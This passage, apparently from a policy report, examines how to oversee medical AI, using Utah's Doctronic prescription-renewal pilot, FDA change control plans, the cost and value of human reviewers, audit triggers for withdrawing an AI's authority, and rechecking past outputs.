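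Utah could run a similar trial of prescription renewals. Suppose 0.5 percent of patients who renew in the usual way suffer serious harm from a drug within six months. If the AI is no worse, a trial with about 2,500 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. The trial would take longer than reviewing 250 prescriptions, but it would reveal harm that neither the AI nor its reviewers had noticed.

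### Systems that change after approval

MASAI enrolled patients in 2021 and 2022, so by the time its main results appeared, hospitals could be using a newer version of the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this problem through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorized in 2022. A manufacturer seeking approval for a device can submit a plan that includes the changes it expects to make, the method and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

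A plan for mammography software might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new scanner. If the new version finds at least as many cancers in a specified test without raising more false alarms, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails the test, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for a different disease, would normally need a new application.

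These plans let manufacturers fix faults quickly without allowing them to change whatever they like. But testing the software alone won't show how an update affects the people who review its output. Reviewers may check a more accurate version less carefully, so a hospital should measure again what share of errors they catch.

No such plan governs Doctronic's chatbot. Perrone reports that the FDA has not authorized any AI chatbots, and the company considers its service part of medical practice, which states regulate. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that physicians thought it had referred too cautiously. The tuned version might also approve some requests that the old one had rightly referred. The agreement's phases are based on the number of patients, regardless of which version handled them. A safer rule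 would require running both versions on past requests and having physicians review every case in which the versions' decisions differ.

### Should the human check stay?

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants regulators to stop depending on individual clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. He argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to do so, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He would have developers test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight, and experts audit random samples once it is in use. He cites a pneumonia detector that worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray would be unlikely to notice this, but testing the detector at several hospitals would reveal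 it.

Keeping a clinician in charge can also be unfair to the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who believes a thyroid nodule is harmless when an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's output may lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it requires extra paperwork and exposes the doctor to liability if the AI is right.

The experiments on human and AI pairs support part of Price's case, since the pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. But an average can hide rare, serious failures. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 renewals and gets 100 wrong, five of them dangerously. Reviewers correct 60 of these, including four of the dangerous ones, but they also wrongly hold up 2 percent of the 9,900 sound renewals. Review has increased the number of mistakes from 100 to 238, so it would look harmful in a study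 that measured only accuracy. Yet it has prevented four dangerous renewals while increasing minor mistakes by 142. It is worth keeping if one dangerous renewal is worse than about 36 minor mistakes.

But delaying a sound prescription renewal could seriously harm a patient, such as one who runs out of heart medication while waiting for a physician. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, though most of those deaths have nothing to do with slow renewals.

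Random audits can't fully replace the reviewers in this example. If the AI makes 2,000 renewals a month, one in 1,000 of them dangerous, and auditors examine 200, they have only an 18 percent chance of seeing a dangerous one in any month. On average, they would wait more than five months to see one. Automatically blocking known dangerous combinations and keeping human review for the riskiest drugs would help more.

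Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, describe another way to divide the work. In their example, the AI makes the final diagnosis for prostate scans that it confidently rates as free of significant cancer, and radiologists read the rest. They cite an estimate that this kind of sorting reduces radiologists' work by 12.5 percent. The main danger is that the AI will confidently clear a scan that does show significant cancer, because no radiologist will look at it.

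Having someone to hold responsible is a weaker reason to keep a reviewer. Every renewal in Utah carries a physician's name, but under Doctronic's agreement, the state won't discipline physicians just for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the AI. That is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but the patient can't tell from the name who checked the renewal. The state also requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance for AI or to insure themselves. A harmed patient may be better off suing an insured company than a physician who was only named on the renewal.

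Lost skill matters more, even though the evidence for it is mixed, because auditors can only recognize bad renewals if they know how to make good ones. Oskowitz told Perrone that he expects AI to let each doctor manage thousands more patients. If the AI then failed, those doctors would have far more patients than they could treat. An institution should therefore remove the human check only after a trial has compared the AI with and without reviewers, counting serious errors separately, and only if enough trained people remain to take the work back.

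### When to withdraw authority

An institution should decide in advance what will make it withdraw an AI's authority, because people may find reasons to excuse a bad result afterwards. Suppose auditors examine 200 of an AI's outputs each month and normally find about two errors. The institution could return to full review whenever they find six or more. If the true error rate stayed at 1 percent, chance alone would trigger this rule about once every five years. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the rule would have a 94 percent chance of triggering in the first month. At 3 percent, the chance would be only 56 percent, so a smaller increase could take a few months to detect.

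Some events should return a system to full review the first time they happen. In Utah's pilots for acne and physical therapy, a company must report a severe injury, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours, and the system goes back to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement has no equivalent automatic step. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. An untested update, a new group of patients or a fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch should also prompt a return to closer review.

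In Utah, a pharmacist can stop a single renewal by referring it to a physician, and a patient can ask for a physician at any time. The state or the company can stop the whole system by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the medical board can only advise. The state and the company both have some reason to hesitate, because fostering innovation is one of the state AI office's official aims and the company would lose business. Automatic triggers and expiry dates are useful because they don't depend on either party. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing beyond that required a new decision.

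Shojaei and colleagues explain that EU law requires manufacturers of medical AI to report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity, preserve the state of the system during the investigation, and take corrective action. Unlike the AI Act, the EU's medical device law also requires them to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, which could be the first sign of a fault that will later hurt someone.

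A state can also narrow an AI system's authority without ending it, as Utah did when it removed flecainide. Ending that authority suddenly could leave patients without medication, so someone has to be ready to handle their renewals.

### Re-examining past outputs

Withdrawing authority doesn't correct what the AI has already done. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in 2015, but it still had to recheck tens of thousands of old ones. If Doctronic discovered a fault that had lasted two months, at 2,000 a month, it would have 4,000 renewals to recheck. At ten minutes each, that is almost 670 hours of work. Doctronic should start with the drugs that could do the most harm and with patients who still have pills to take.

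To find these cases, the company needs to know which version of the software handled each renewal and what information it used. Its agreement requires it to log every decision and to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI. But the state exempted the AI from a rule requiring telehealth providers to create medical records and make them available to patients. A patient's next doctor might therefore see only that a pharmacy had dispensed the drug.

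A wrong renewal can also affect later decisions. The pharmacy database will list it like any other, so the next clinician or AI to check the database may take it as evidence that the patient should be on the drug. Doctronic's proposal describes using clinical outcomes to train its AI, so the error could influence the next version. Correcting it therefore means marking it in the pharmacy's records, telling the patient's doctors and removing it from the training data.

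The institution should also recalculate the results that justified the AI's authority. If physicians approved 20 of the faulty renewals during phase one, the pilot's results include them as 20 agreements. The state would have to recount them as errors and decide whether the system should ever have left that phase.
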